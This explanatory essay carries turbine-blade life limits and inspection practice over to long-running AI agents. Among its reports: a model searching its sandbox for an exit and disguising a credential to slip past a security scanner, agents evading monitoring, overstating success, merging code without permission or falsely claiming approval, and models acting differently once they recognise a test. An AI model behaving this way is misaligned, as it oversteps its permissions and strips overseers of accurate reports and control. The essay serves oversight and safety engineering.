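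Their result also holds only if each step is no more likely to succeed in service than in the test, whatever the agent has done before. They acknowledge that the test does not check this. Whether this condition holds is the central question in setting a permitted running time, because ageing means that an agent's chance of failure depends on its history.

Published results often omit the information these calculations need. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how AI developers report zero or near-zero results and finds that some counts cover repeated attempts at one task, while others cover many tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A rate of 0% reported without the number of trials may have been rounded down from a small number of events. The company should state how many copies it ran, for how many sessions, with what mix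 of work and how it detected failures.

### Does a life-fraction sum work for an agent?

An operator might want to use the life-fraction rule for an agent that alternates between quiet and busy periods. If the agent lasted 100 sessions in quiet work and 40 in busy work, then 30 quiet sessions and 12 busy ones would use 0.3 + 0.3, or 60% of its life. In terms of the Weibull curve, the assumption is

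S = exp(−(t₁/λ₁ + t₂/λ₂)^k)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the scales for quiet and busy work. This can be correct even with wear-out, but only if both kinds of work cause the same sort of ageing at different speeds. One number must then describe everything about the agent's past that affects its future risk.

Chen's compaction tests give a reason to doubt this. Agents often broke a rule after several compactions, but never while the rule was still in the full context. So if the compactions had come before the rule, the agents would probably have obeyed it. Any sum that counts these events is the same in either order, but the risk is very different.

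Order matters in metal too, but engineers can check the sum against scrap records to see how large the error usually is. Pan and colleagues recommend testing persistent agents on contradictions, deletions and recovery of earlier states, all of which depend on what came before.

The company could test the life-fraction sum by giving 60 copies 25 busy sessions followed by 25 quiet ones, and another 60 copies the same work with the quiet sessions first. Both groups would then complete ten identical sessions, so that any difference between them doesn't just reflect their latest requests. At session 60, the engineers would present the same misleading offers to temporary copies from both groups. If one group accepts clearly more offers, the company should not use the sum. If the groups do equally well, the sum has passed one test for those two kinds of work, but rule changes or new tools could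 still make it unreliable.

Until such tests succeed, the company's full-length runs should include the worst realistic order of events. The company should also keep a separate count of sessions, compactions and rule changes for each memory. US aviation rules require a similar record for life-limited parts. The eCFR, the online federal rulebook, uses the term "life status" for a part's accumulated hours or flights. If the company moves an old memory into a new copy of the agent, the count should move with it.

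## Set inspection intervals and choose between reset, repair and withdrawal

A limit of 60 sessions protects the company if its purchasing agents deteriorate at about the expected rate. Some copies may deteriorate much sooner, so the company also has to inspect them before they reach the limit and decide what to do with any that fail.

### Work out the interval from two times

Inspection helps only if damage can be detected before it becomes dangerous. The engineer therefore needs to know when an inspection could first detect the damage and when the damage makes failure unacceptably likely. At least two inspections should fall between those times, so that the second can catch damage the first missed.

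If an inspection has a probability q of detecting a fault that is present, and n inspections fall between the two times, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − q)^n

The interval is the length of the gap divided by n.

In this invented example, a purchasing agent gradually loses track of its spending rules. The fault becomes detectable at session 24 and dangerous at session 48, and each inspection catches it 80% of the time. Fitting two inspections into those 24 sessions requires one every 12 sessions. Inspections after sessions 24 and 36 can catch the fault, but one after session 48 is too late. The last column of the table assumes that 20 of the 200 copies develop the fault.

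| Interval | Inspections that can catch the fault in time | Chance that all miss it | Faulty copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 sessions | After session 24 | 20% | 4 |
| 12 sessions | After sessions 24 and 36 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 8 sessions | After sessions 24, 32 and 40 | 0.8% | 0.16 |
| 6 sessions | After sessions 24, 30, 36 and 42 | 0.16% | 0.03 |

These figures assume that each inspection has an independent 80% chance of catching a fault. That is too optimistic if the inspector always asks the same questions. Suppose half of the misses come from faults that those questions cannot reveal. Two inspections would then miss 11% of faults instead of 4%, and no number of further inspections would bring the figure below 10%. The company should therefore vary its tests as well as repeat them.

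Copies may also deteriorate at different speeds. If a fault takes only 15 sessions to go from detectable to dangerous and can start at any time, inspecting every 12 sessions usually allows just one inspection in that window, and the average chance of missing the fault is 16%. To guarantee two inspections, the company would need to inspect every 7 sessions. It should base the interval on the fastest deterioration it considers plausible, not on the average.

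False alarms add to the cost. With an interval of 12 sessions, the fleet needs 800 inspections before session 60. If healthy copies raise an alarm in 5% of their inspections, the company will get nearly 40 false alarms and about 19 real ones. It should run a second, different test before resetting any copy.

The company can estimate both times from the temptation trials it has already planned. A more sensitive test helps as much as frequent inspection. If the company could detect the fault at session 12, the gap would be 36 sessions and it could inspect every 18. But some failures give almost no warning. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was safe at round 50 and unsafe by round 60, so inspections 12 rounds apart could have missed the change.

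### What inspectors can see in a turbine

Recommended intervals are similar for most makes of gas turbine, according to TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*. Inspectors check the combustor after 8,000 equivalent operating hours and the hot-gas parts, including the turbine blades, after 24,000, which is nearly three years of steady running. Equivalent hours count starts and other hard use as extra running time. GE Vernova's *Best practices*, which introduces the company's maintenance guide for large gas turbines, also advises owners to consider how they plan to run the plant and how skilled their staff are.

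At each inspection, the inspector decides what to repair or replace so that the turbine can run safely until the next scheduled inspection.

In an assembled aircraft engine, inspectors usually rely on a borescope, a thin camera inserted through a small opening. It shows missing pieces, burns and worn surfaces, but not cracks where the surrounding structure hides the blade, or changes inside the metal such as rafting.

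### The Trent 1000 blades that broke early

The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, one of two engine types for the Boeing 787, has a row of 114 intermediate-pressure turbine blades behind the high-pressure ones. Blades in this row broke in 11 incidents between October 2015 and August 2019. ANSV's *Serious Incident Aircraft B787-8 registration marks LN-LND*, the Italian air safety investigators' final report on the last of them, attributes all 11 to corrosion fatigue, in which corrosion helps a crack start and repeated loading makes it grow until the remaining metal breaks.

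The blades' single-crystal structure did not protect them from this kind of damage. Their protective coating ended partway down the shank, near where the blade fits into the disc, and cracks typically started at the coating's edge. Calculated temperatures and stresses there were modest for the alloy, so an engineer considering only creep would have had little reason to worry about that area.

In November 2016, after five failures, Rolls-Royce introduced redesigned blades. It could not refit every engine at once, so it used a model to decide how long each could wait. The New Zealand Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018) explains that the model used each engine's operating data to predict how many cycles (runs from start to stop) would pass before a crack reached a critical depth. Rolls-Royce then subtracted a margin to set the limit. It shortened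 the limit for particular airlines where its examination of their used blades showed a need.

It had too few blade samples to make that adjustment for Air New Zealand. On 5 and 6 December 2017, two of the airline's engines lost blades during the climb, after 1,545 and 1,453 cycles. The second engine was 192 cycles short of its scheduled removal, about 12% of its permitted total. Both aircraft landed safely.

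Rolls-Royce responded by cutting 400 cycles from the limit for Air New Zealand and making similar cuts for other airlines with little data. The lower limit would have taken both engines out of service before their blades broke. The European regulator, EASA, also ordered airlines not to fit two high-cycle engines to the same aircraft. If one engine fails, the other has to work harder, and the extra load could break blades that have the same cracks.

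One of the cracks was deeper than the model's critical depth, so the Transport Accident Investigation Commission thought the model might have understated how fast the crack grew. Rolls-Royce, the manufacturer, replied that both crack depths, 6.2 and 5.9 mm, were in line with its predictions, and left the basic model unchanged.

Within a year, however, Rolls-Royce had stopped using the model to manage the fleet. According to ANSV, one of the New Zealand engines had further damage that could have made a turbine disc spin too fast and burst. In October 2018 Rolls-Royce replaced the model's predictions with conservative fixed limits based on failure rates at different airlines.

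Even with these limits, Rolls-Royce calculated that about four more blades would break in the 180 affected engines, with an expected 0.27 hazardous events among those failures, and accepted that risk. The second of those failures came on 10 August 2019, when a blade in the left engine of a 787 leaving Rome broke after 1,210 of its permitted 1,410 cycles. Rolls-Royce estimated that 38 kg of metal left the engine. Hot fragments fell on the town of Fiumicino and damaged cars and buildings, but injured nobody.

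Routine checks could not have found the crack because a borescope can't reach that part of the blade and the engine's sensors recorded no significant change before the failure. Afterwards, a borescope inspection of the right engine found only acceptable erosion in another row of blades. But when technicians removed the intermediate-pressure blades and tested them with eddy currents, small electric currents that a crack disturbs, they found cracks in 92.

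Cycle count was also a poor guide to an individual engine's condition. The blades in the right engine had completed 1,337 cycles, more than those in the left. Their deepest crack was 3.47 mm, compared with 6.03 mm in the blade that broke. The two engines had different histories before they flew together on this aircraft.

Rolls-Royce shortened the limits again in September 2019, and EASA made the change mandatory the next month. The lasting remedy was the redesigned blade, made of a different alloy and coated over its whole surface. By October 2020, 99% of the flying fleet had new blades, according to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Commission resolution to close inquiries* (2020).

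The life model failed partly because nobody fully understood the damage. In its 2017 order, EASA attributed the damage to sulphidation, which Rolls-Royce describes as a reaction between contaminants and air at high temperature. Later laboratory work found too little contamination for ordinary sulphidation to explain the cracks. When ANSV published its report, Rolls-Royce was still studying how the cracks started and how different routes and airports affected them. The model could estimate crack growth from the blades Rolls-Royce had examined, but not the effect of local conditions those blades had never been exposed to.

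The company with the purchasing agents could make a similar mistake by applying a limit from well-studied departments to a new one. It should give copies in the new department a shorter limit until it has inspected enough of them. If no available test can detect a fault before it becomes dangerous, the company needs a better test, a shorter running time or a different design, because more frequent inspections won't help.

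### Probes, replays and whole-run monitoring

The simplest inspection of an agent uses fixed probes, the same questions or small tasks each time, so a change in the answers is easier to attribute to the agent. As with the temptation trials, the inspector should give the probes to a temporary copy of the agent.

Good probes also help locate the fault. Zhu and colleagues ask the same form of question about facts that have changed and facts that never changed. If an agent does worse only on the changed facts, it has trouble with updates rather than with memory in general. The company could similarly have a copy place one order under a spending rule that changed last month and another under a rule that has always applied.

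Fixed probes find only the faults someone thought to test for, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises an inspection. Replayed tasks are more realistic. The company takes a past job, preferably one that went wrong, recreates the files and messages the agent had at the time, and gives the job to a temporary copy of the current agent. One replay is not enough, because the agent may act differently each time. If it misbehaves in 30% of attempts, the company needs nine attempts for a better than 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

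In whole-run monitoring, a second program reads the agent's actions as they happen and looks for signs that the agent is heading for something it has no permission to do. The monitor can catch problems that no tester predicted, without waiting for the next inspection. But it checks only the agent's actions, so it can miss an outdated spending limit that sits in memory for weeks without affecting any order, much as the cracked blade in Rome had no effect on the engine's sensors. A probe could find that limit before a large order depends on it.

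The company therefore needs all of these checks, but some more often than others. It can monitor every session, run probes every 12 sessions and replay old incidents whenever it changes the agent.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most detailed public account of such checks in use. It describes a general-purpose model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's staff were using the model under monitoring and with limited access when it began to take unwanted actions that the company's earlier evaluations had not revealed.

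In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to report the results only on an internal message channel, but the contest rules asked entrants to post them publicly, and the model followed the contest rules. Its restricted environment blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions, found one and posted its result.

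In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. It stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that approves or blocks single actions may miss where the sequence is leading.

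OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the incidents. Improvement on these tests correlated with safer behaviour in actual use. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. After it trained the model to retain them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. A new monitor reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

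Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards by the time of the account, several weeks later. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

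OpenAI's account is good evidence that a limited release can expose failures that earlier tests miss, but weaker evidence about how well the remedies work. OpenAI does not state how many runs it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm, so an outsider cannot calculate a detection rate like the 80% in the example. OpenAI also changed the model and its safeguards together, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed. The finding about instructions suggests a risk that grows during a run, but the account does not show how quickly it grows, so it cannot be used to set a time limit.

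The low-severity cases also deserve caution. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. Similarly, the first ten failures of the Trent 1000 engine counted as minor because the worst result was a shutdown, although examination of the seventh showed that a disc could have burst. A company that grades incidents should record both what happened and what could easily have happened.

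OpenAI's investigators had an advantage because the model stated its purpose openly. But the UK AI Security Institute (2026) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

### What a reset restores, loses and leaves behind

Workshops can restore some used turbine blades by heating the alloy until its strengthening particles dissolve, then cooling it in a controlled way so that fine particles form again. High gas pressure during the heating can close cavities inside the metal, but not cracks that reach the surface, because the gas enters them. The treatment also doesn't replace metal lost to corrosion. In a single-crystal blade, the heat can cause new grains to grow where the metal has deformed, creating the weak grain boundaries that single-crystal casting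 avoids.

A planned software restart is simpler. The operator stops a server before it runs short of memory, then starts the same program with its memory empty. The fault that used up the memory is still there, so the operator will have to restart the program again after a similar time.

Resetting an agent is usually closer to a restart. The model, harness and flow of requests stay the same, so the same problem may return at about the same age. Rebuilding a damaged memory from the original records is more like heat treatment, since it is meant to repair the agent's state without discarding everything. Both can introduce new faults. For example, the model that rewrites the memory may leave out a rule.

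A full reset also removes useful knowledge. A purchasing agent may have learned that one supplier always delivers late or that the laboratory needs a particular brand of gloves, and it may be halfway through an order. The reset can also destroy evidence, so engineers should save the faulty copy before clearing it. Rolls-Royce learned about the danger to the turbine disc only because investigators took a failed engine apart.

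Anything outside the agent's context and memory survives the reset. Orders stay placed, emails stay sent, and a supplier given access to the company's systems keeps it until somebody revokes it. If the old copy wrote a mistaken rule into a shared document, the new copy may read it and repeat the mistake. In OpenAI's case, staff quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

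The company can lose less by returning to a saved state instead of starting from nothing. But it has to choose the right one. Suppose a copy passes its inspection after session 24 and fails the next, after session 36. The state saved at session 24 may look safe, but the inspection could have missed the fault. If the fault was equally likely to become detectable in the 12 sessions before that inspection as in the 12 after it, there is a one in six chance that the saved state already contains it:

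0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.167

The company can retest the saved state as often as it likes, whereas an airline can't retest a blade as it was 12 flights ago. Two more clean results would reduce the chance to below 1%, provided the tests don't all miss the same faults. If any doubt remains, the company can go back to session 12 and manually add the verified facts and current rules from the later sessions.

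### Reset, repair or withdraw

The choice depends on where the fault is and whether it comes back. For the purchasing agent, the company could decide as follows.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| An old copy fails, a new copy passes and clearing the memory removes the fault | Reset, and shorten the interval if the fault appeared earlier than expected |
| The fault returns after every reset | Keep resetting for now, but repair the memory system, the harness or the instructions |
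| New copies fail as well | Withdraw the agent or the affected function until a repair passes the tests |
| No test gives enough warning and the payment system cannot contain the damage | Withdraw the agent |

Withdrawal can be partial. The company could stop the agent from choosing new suppliers but still let it reorder printer paper. Similarly, after its two failures, Air New Zealand kept flying the 787 but voluntarily reduced the longest permitted single-engine flight to an airport from 330 minutes to 240.

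Frequent resets can hide the need for a repair. If the company resets every copy at session 24, it may see no more unauthorised purchases, but the fault remains. The purchases could return if one copy misses its reset or one department works twice as fast. For the Trent 1000 fleet, shorter limits were a temporary measure while Rolls-Royce replaced the blades.

A repair also makes some of the company's evidence outdated, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever the change affects. If an agent changes its own configuration and keeps the change, they would treat that as a repair too, with a version number and new tests. For example, a better search program could change which rules the purchasing agent finds, so the old detection and danger times might both be wrong. The company should return to the shorter inspection interval until it has measured both times again.

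After a reset, the engineers should restart the session count only for what they have actually cleared.

### Run a few copies ahead of the rest

According to ANSV, Rolls-Royce takes some of its redesigned blades out of service early and examines them for cracks. When ANSV published its report, Rolls-Royce had found none of the earlier defects.

The company can get similar warning by letting a few copies run ahead of the others. A person should approve every order these copies place, since they will be the first to reach any dangerous age. Their lead must be long enough for the company to act on any fault it finds in them. In the example, inspections might not find the fault in a leading copy until shortly before session 48. If a repair takes as long as ten sessions, the leading copies must be at least ten sessions ahead so that the company can finish it before the rest of the fleet reaches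 session 48.

A handful of leading copies will probably reveal only common faults. With ten leading copies, the chance that at least one develops a fault is 89% if the fault eventually affects 20% of all copies, but below 10% if it affects 1%. Temptation trials on the leading copies' saved states could give earlier warning.

Ten leading copies in calm departments would give little warning about those in demanding ones, much as blades from other airlines gave too little warning about Air New Zealand's. If the company can afford only ten, it should place several where staff press hardest or rules change most often.

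Staggering the ages of the other copies would also help. If all 200 started on the same day, a fault that appears at session 48 could affect much of the fleet in the same week. EASA's order on pairing engines suggests a similar precaution for agents that work in pairs. If one agent places orders and another approves them, the company should not let both run for many sessions on the same memory, since the approving agent may then have the same outdated rule as the agent it checks.

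### Reassessment schedules in law and company policy

Existing rules mostly tie reviews to the calendar or to changes in the system. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a certificate for a high-risk AI system lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further improvement to a model.

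None of these periods is based on measurements of how agents drift during use. They apply to a type of system, a developer's procedures or a model under development, whereas the purchasing agent's limit applies to one copy and its accumulated history. At one session per working day, a copy would reach session 48 in less than ten weeks, long before an annual review.

A calendar date is still useful for checking whether anybody has kept the records, investigated the alarms and updated the tests. The company should set the inspection interval separately, based on when the fault becomes detectable and when it becomes dangerous in its own systems, and keep the interval short until it has measured both times in several groups of copies. If it later finds that the fault takes 40 sessions rather than 24 to go from detectable to dangerous, it can extend the interval from 12 sessions to 20.

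## Differences between an AI system and a metal blade that testing must allow for

Test results are a sound basis for an inspection interval only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in service. A metal specimen creeps in a laboratory furnace as it would in an engine at the same temperature and stress, because metal cannot detect a test. An AI purchasing agent could behave differently in a test if anything it reads suggests that an offer came from a tester.

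### Agents that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that called it a test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models achieved 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

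This measures an ability that the models may not use unless asked. Other researchers look for signs that they do use it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on its tests of a model) estimated from the model's internal activity that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. A later measure counts only cases where this awareness seems to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, and objects that the company does not report how much the model's behaviour changes or in which direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often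 that the results were unreliable.

Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one environment. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports a similar pattern, in which models covertly misbehave more when researchers suppress their awareness of the test.

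*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite finding at OpenAI. In long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, all six models tested behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose shifted the results far in opposite directions. That may help explain peralice's result, since the added line named agent behaviour as the thing being measured.

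An evaluator therefore cannot correct for test recognition with a fixed factor, and recognition that changes with age could hide wear-out completely. An older copy has seen more of the simulator and may recognise it more easily. In the earlier example, copies accept 0.5% of misleading offers at session 15 and 2% at session 60. If they recognise 20% of the trials at session 15 and 80% at session 60, and refuse every offer they recognise, the company will measure an acceptance rate of 0.4% at both ages.

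Clean results are also weaker evidence if agents can recognise tests. The company's 300 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on the chance of failure. If the agents recognised 80% of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 60 runs provide evidence about normal behaviour, and the bound rises to 4.9%. Accelerated tests are probably the easiest to recognise, because they pack unusual events together. Inspections that repeat the same probes can also be recognised.

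Realistic material is the best available remedy. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations partly for this reason. But Li and colleagues found that a model's judgement of whether a conversation was real depended on which family of models had written it, even after they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. The purchasing company should therefore start its trials from the saved states of its own working agents and deliver the offers in the same format as real supplier messages. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats reactions to a test's format separately from genuine awareness of being tested.

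The company can also compare test and service for a failure that is common and cheap, such as a duplicate order. If copies duplicate 3% of orders in both, the simulator is at least realistic in that respect. The match doesn't show how the copies would handle a payment large enough to bankrupt the company. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that every measure of test awareness, including measures of a model's internal activity, needs data from real deployment to validate it. Nobody wants to collect those data for the most dangerous actions.

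Another proposal is to rely on long records of behaviour, which are harder to fake than the results of a short test. *In Search of Lost Time* suggests training a system on everything up to a date T, examining its conduct after T, and repeating this for many dates. The essay draws on Takens's theorem. For a smooth system whose state has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive readings of almost any single quantity are enough to reconstruct that state. The theorem assumes that the system stays the same and does not manipulate the readings, and the essay concedes that "a perfect actor might keep acting". Long records are still useful against an agent that behaves well only when it notices a test, because it must notice every test to avoid detection.

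### Harm that comes from competence

Creep weakens a blade, but an agent can cause harm with all its abilities intact, by pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model asked to find obscure facts on the web worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. OpenAI's long-running model also did something unintended when it spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment.

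Developers see the same behaviour in ordinary work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity showed awareness that they were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model did it to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

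*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a much higher figure from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents evaded monitoring in severe ways in about 2% of sessions and overstated their success in severe ways in about another 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the code.

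The two rates are hard to compare because their definitions, models and units of exposure all differ. The difference in units alone could explain a large gap. If a session contained 200 completions, a 0.01% chance in each would add up to about 2% per session.

Resetting an agent does little about this kind of failure, because a new copy has the same abilities and will probably look for the same way around if it is given the same blocked task. The risk depends on how often the agent meets an obstacle and how long it keeps trying, so it is more useful to limit the time or number of attempts after a block. A company could let an agent work for 60 sessions but stop it after ten minutes of trying to get past a refusal.

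Average failure rates can also hide a growing risk. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as

risk = chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

If a better model cuts violations from 2% to 0.5% of orders, but the average violation costs $1,000 instead of $100, the expected loss per order rises from $2 to $5.

The time limit may itself become an obstacle to the agent's task. An agent that expects a reset before it can finish an order might rush the order or copy its notes to a shared document. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies tests how agents respond to a limit on their running time. The most direct evasion, tampering with the session counter or the reset, is easy to guard against by keeping both outside the agent's control. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an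 untrusted account. Every consequential action then has to pass a check that the agent cannot disable.

### One trigger can reach every copy

Blades in the same engine creep largely independently. Each has its own crystal alignment, casting pores and local temperature, so they reach the end of their lives at different times. Blades from a bad batch can share a fault in composition, heat treatment or coating, as the vulnerable Trent 1000 blades did. Even those blades cracked at different rates, which gave engineers some time between the earliest failures and the rest.

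Copies of an agent have identical weights and often the same instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can make all of them fail at once, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents failed together in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed over to another. A program scored both agents against fixed rules. When both used the same model, they failed together in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Some of that overlap may come from the work the first agent passed on, but using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Using a model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

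This matters when one agent approves another's orders. If each agent fails on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of cases. With the 90% overlap, both fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent catches only about one in twenty of the first one's failures. Tests that use an AI grader have the same problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

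Extra copies also add less evidence than their number suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents that used the same model to answer the same forecasting questions. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and 200 would be worth only 1.5. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. Part of the correlation must come from some questions being harder than others. Still, an evaluator who gives the same 30 offers to 300 copies has learned about 30 offers, and should vary the offers before adding copies.

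Changing supplier may help less than a buyer would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But that measure exaggerates the models' shared faults, because an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had made a mistake.

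Limiting each copy's running time does not limit the loss from an input that makes every copy fail. Staggering the copies' ages helps when a fault appears at a certain age, but a misleading offer can fool copies of any age. If the payment system lets each of the 200 copies spend $500 before a person steps in, one such offer could cost $100,000. The company therefore needs a spending limit for the whole fleet and a rule that suspends every copy when several attempt similar forbidden orders within an hour. It should also use a different model for approvals, test both agents on the same difficult cases, and count how often they fail together, because multiplying their separate failure rates would overstate the protection.

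### Models change before long-term data exist

The alloys in long creep tests keep the same composition for years, but the model behind an AI agent can be superseded within months. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came between them, on 24 July. A purchasing agent that started work with Mythos 5 on 9 June and ran one session per working day would have reached its 60-session limit after 12 weeks, just as Mythos 5.1 appeared.

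What evaluators know about a model's behaviour can go out of date within months. A warning about measurement hardly changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but it cut cheating by four-fifths in Fable 5.2, which is about ten weeks newer. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

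A new model needs new tests, but some of the old evidence is still useful. The purchasing company might divide the old evidence as follows.

| Evidence from the old model | Use with the new one |
|---|---|
| Records of real requests, offers and rule changes | Still describe the work, until the work itself changes |
| Cases in which an agent failed | Still good tests, but the old pass rates no longer apply |
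| Tests of the payment system's limits | Partly valid, since a more capable model may find a way round them |
| Times at which faults become detectable and dangerous | Starting guesses only |
| Errors of earlier forecasts | Show how well the forecasting method carries over between versions |

Records of AI use also become outdated. OpenAI cautions that people now use AI so differently from a few years ago that older public conversations may not show the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current use.

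Developers already reuse some evidence by assessing how a new model differs from the last one. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 this way, against its August risk report. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. New information about similar systems can therefore weaken a safety claim even if the model's own test results have not changed.

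Simulation gives the company a partial remedy that a blade maker lacks. If the 300 full-length runs take about 30 hours on parallel machines, the company can repeat them for every new model. It should start some of these runs with the old model's memories, because the new model will inherit them. It can keep using the old model until the results are in, if the developer still offers it. A slow fault that appears only with real staff and suppliers will still go undetected until somebody has used the new model for long enough.

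### The environment can change overnight or turn hostile

The polluted air that damaged some Trent 1000 blades was harsher than expected, but it did not adapt to the blades. A fraudulent supplier can try one message after another, find one that works and send it to every copy of an AI system. The average failure rate over ordinary offers is a poor guide to this risk, because the supplier is looking for the worst case.

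Pan and colleagues list hidden instructions, misleading framing and poisoned sources among the dangers, and note that the effects may persist after the original content is gone. For instance, a purchasing agent might read a web page with false bank details for a regular supplier and save them as a correction. The page could disappear the next day, but the agent would still have the note. Models are getting better at resisting such attacks, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of hidden instructions. However, that result covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and attackers can invent others.

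Abrupt changes can also happen without anyone trying to deceive the agent. A new accounting system or a product shortage can take it outside its tested conditions in a day, even if it has only recently started accumulating memory. The company should require human approval for the affected work until it has tested the agent again.

A time limit caps how long a poisoned memory remains in use, though it cannot prevent the attack. If false bank details are equally likely to enter the memory in any session and stay until the next reset, they will remain for about 30 sessions on average when resets come every 60 sessions, and about 10 when they come every 20. This is a reason for resets even if the agent shows no wear-out. But each reset also destroys useful knowledge. Recording the source of each note is a more precise remedy, because the company can then delete everything from the bad source.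 The payment system should also check any change of bank details independently of the agent.

### Whether engineering methods transfer

Pan and colleagues believe that established reliability methods apply to AI once engineers redefine three terms. Stress includes reworded requests, changed documents and hostile content. Repair includes retraining a model or tightening its permissions, and exposure may mean the number of tool calls. They think an engineer can begin without new statistical methods by writing down the failures, conditions and evidence before giving a system more autonomy. They would limit early use to tasks that a person confirms and block irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field. They would also require human approval when a self-improving system makes an important change to itself. In their view, the main obstacle is still the lack of field records.

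Steven Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised safety researchers for rejecting other engineering fields' practices and called for hundreds of pages of specifications with error tolerances. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do what the most capable people do. Byrnes worked as a physicist alongside engineers who built missile guidance systems and instruments for a probe to the Sun, though he does not claim to be an expert in their methods.

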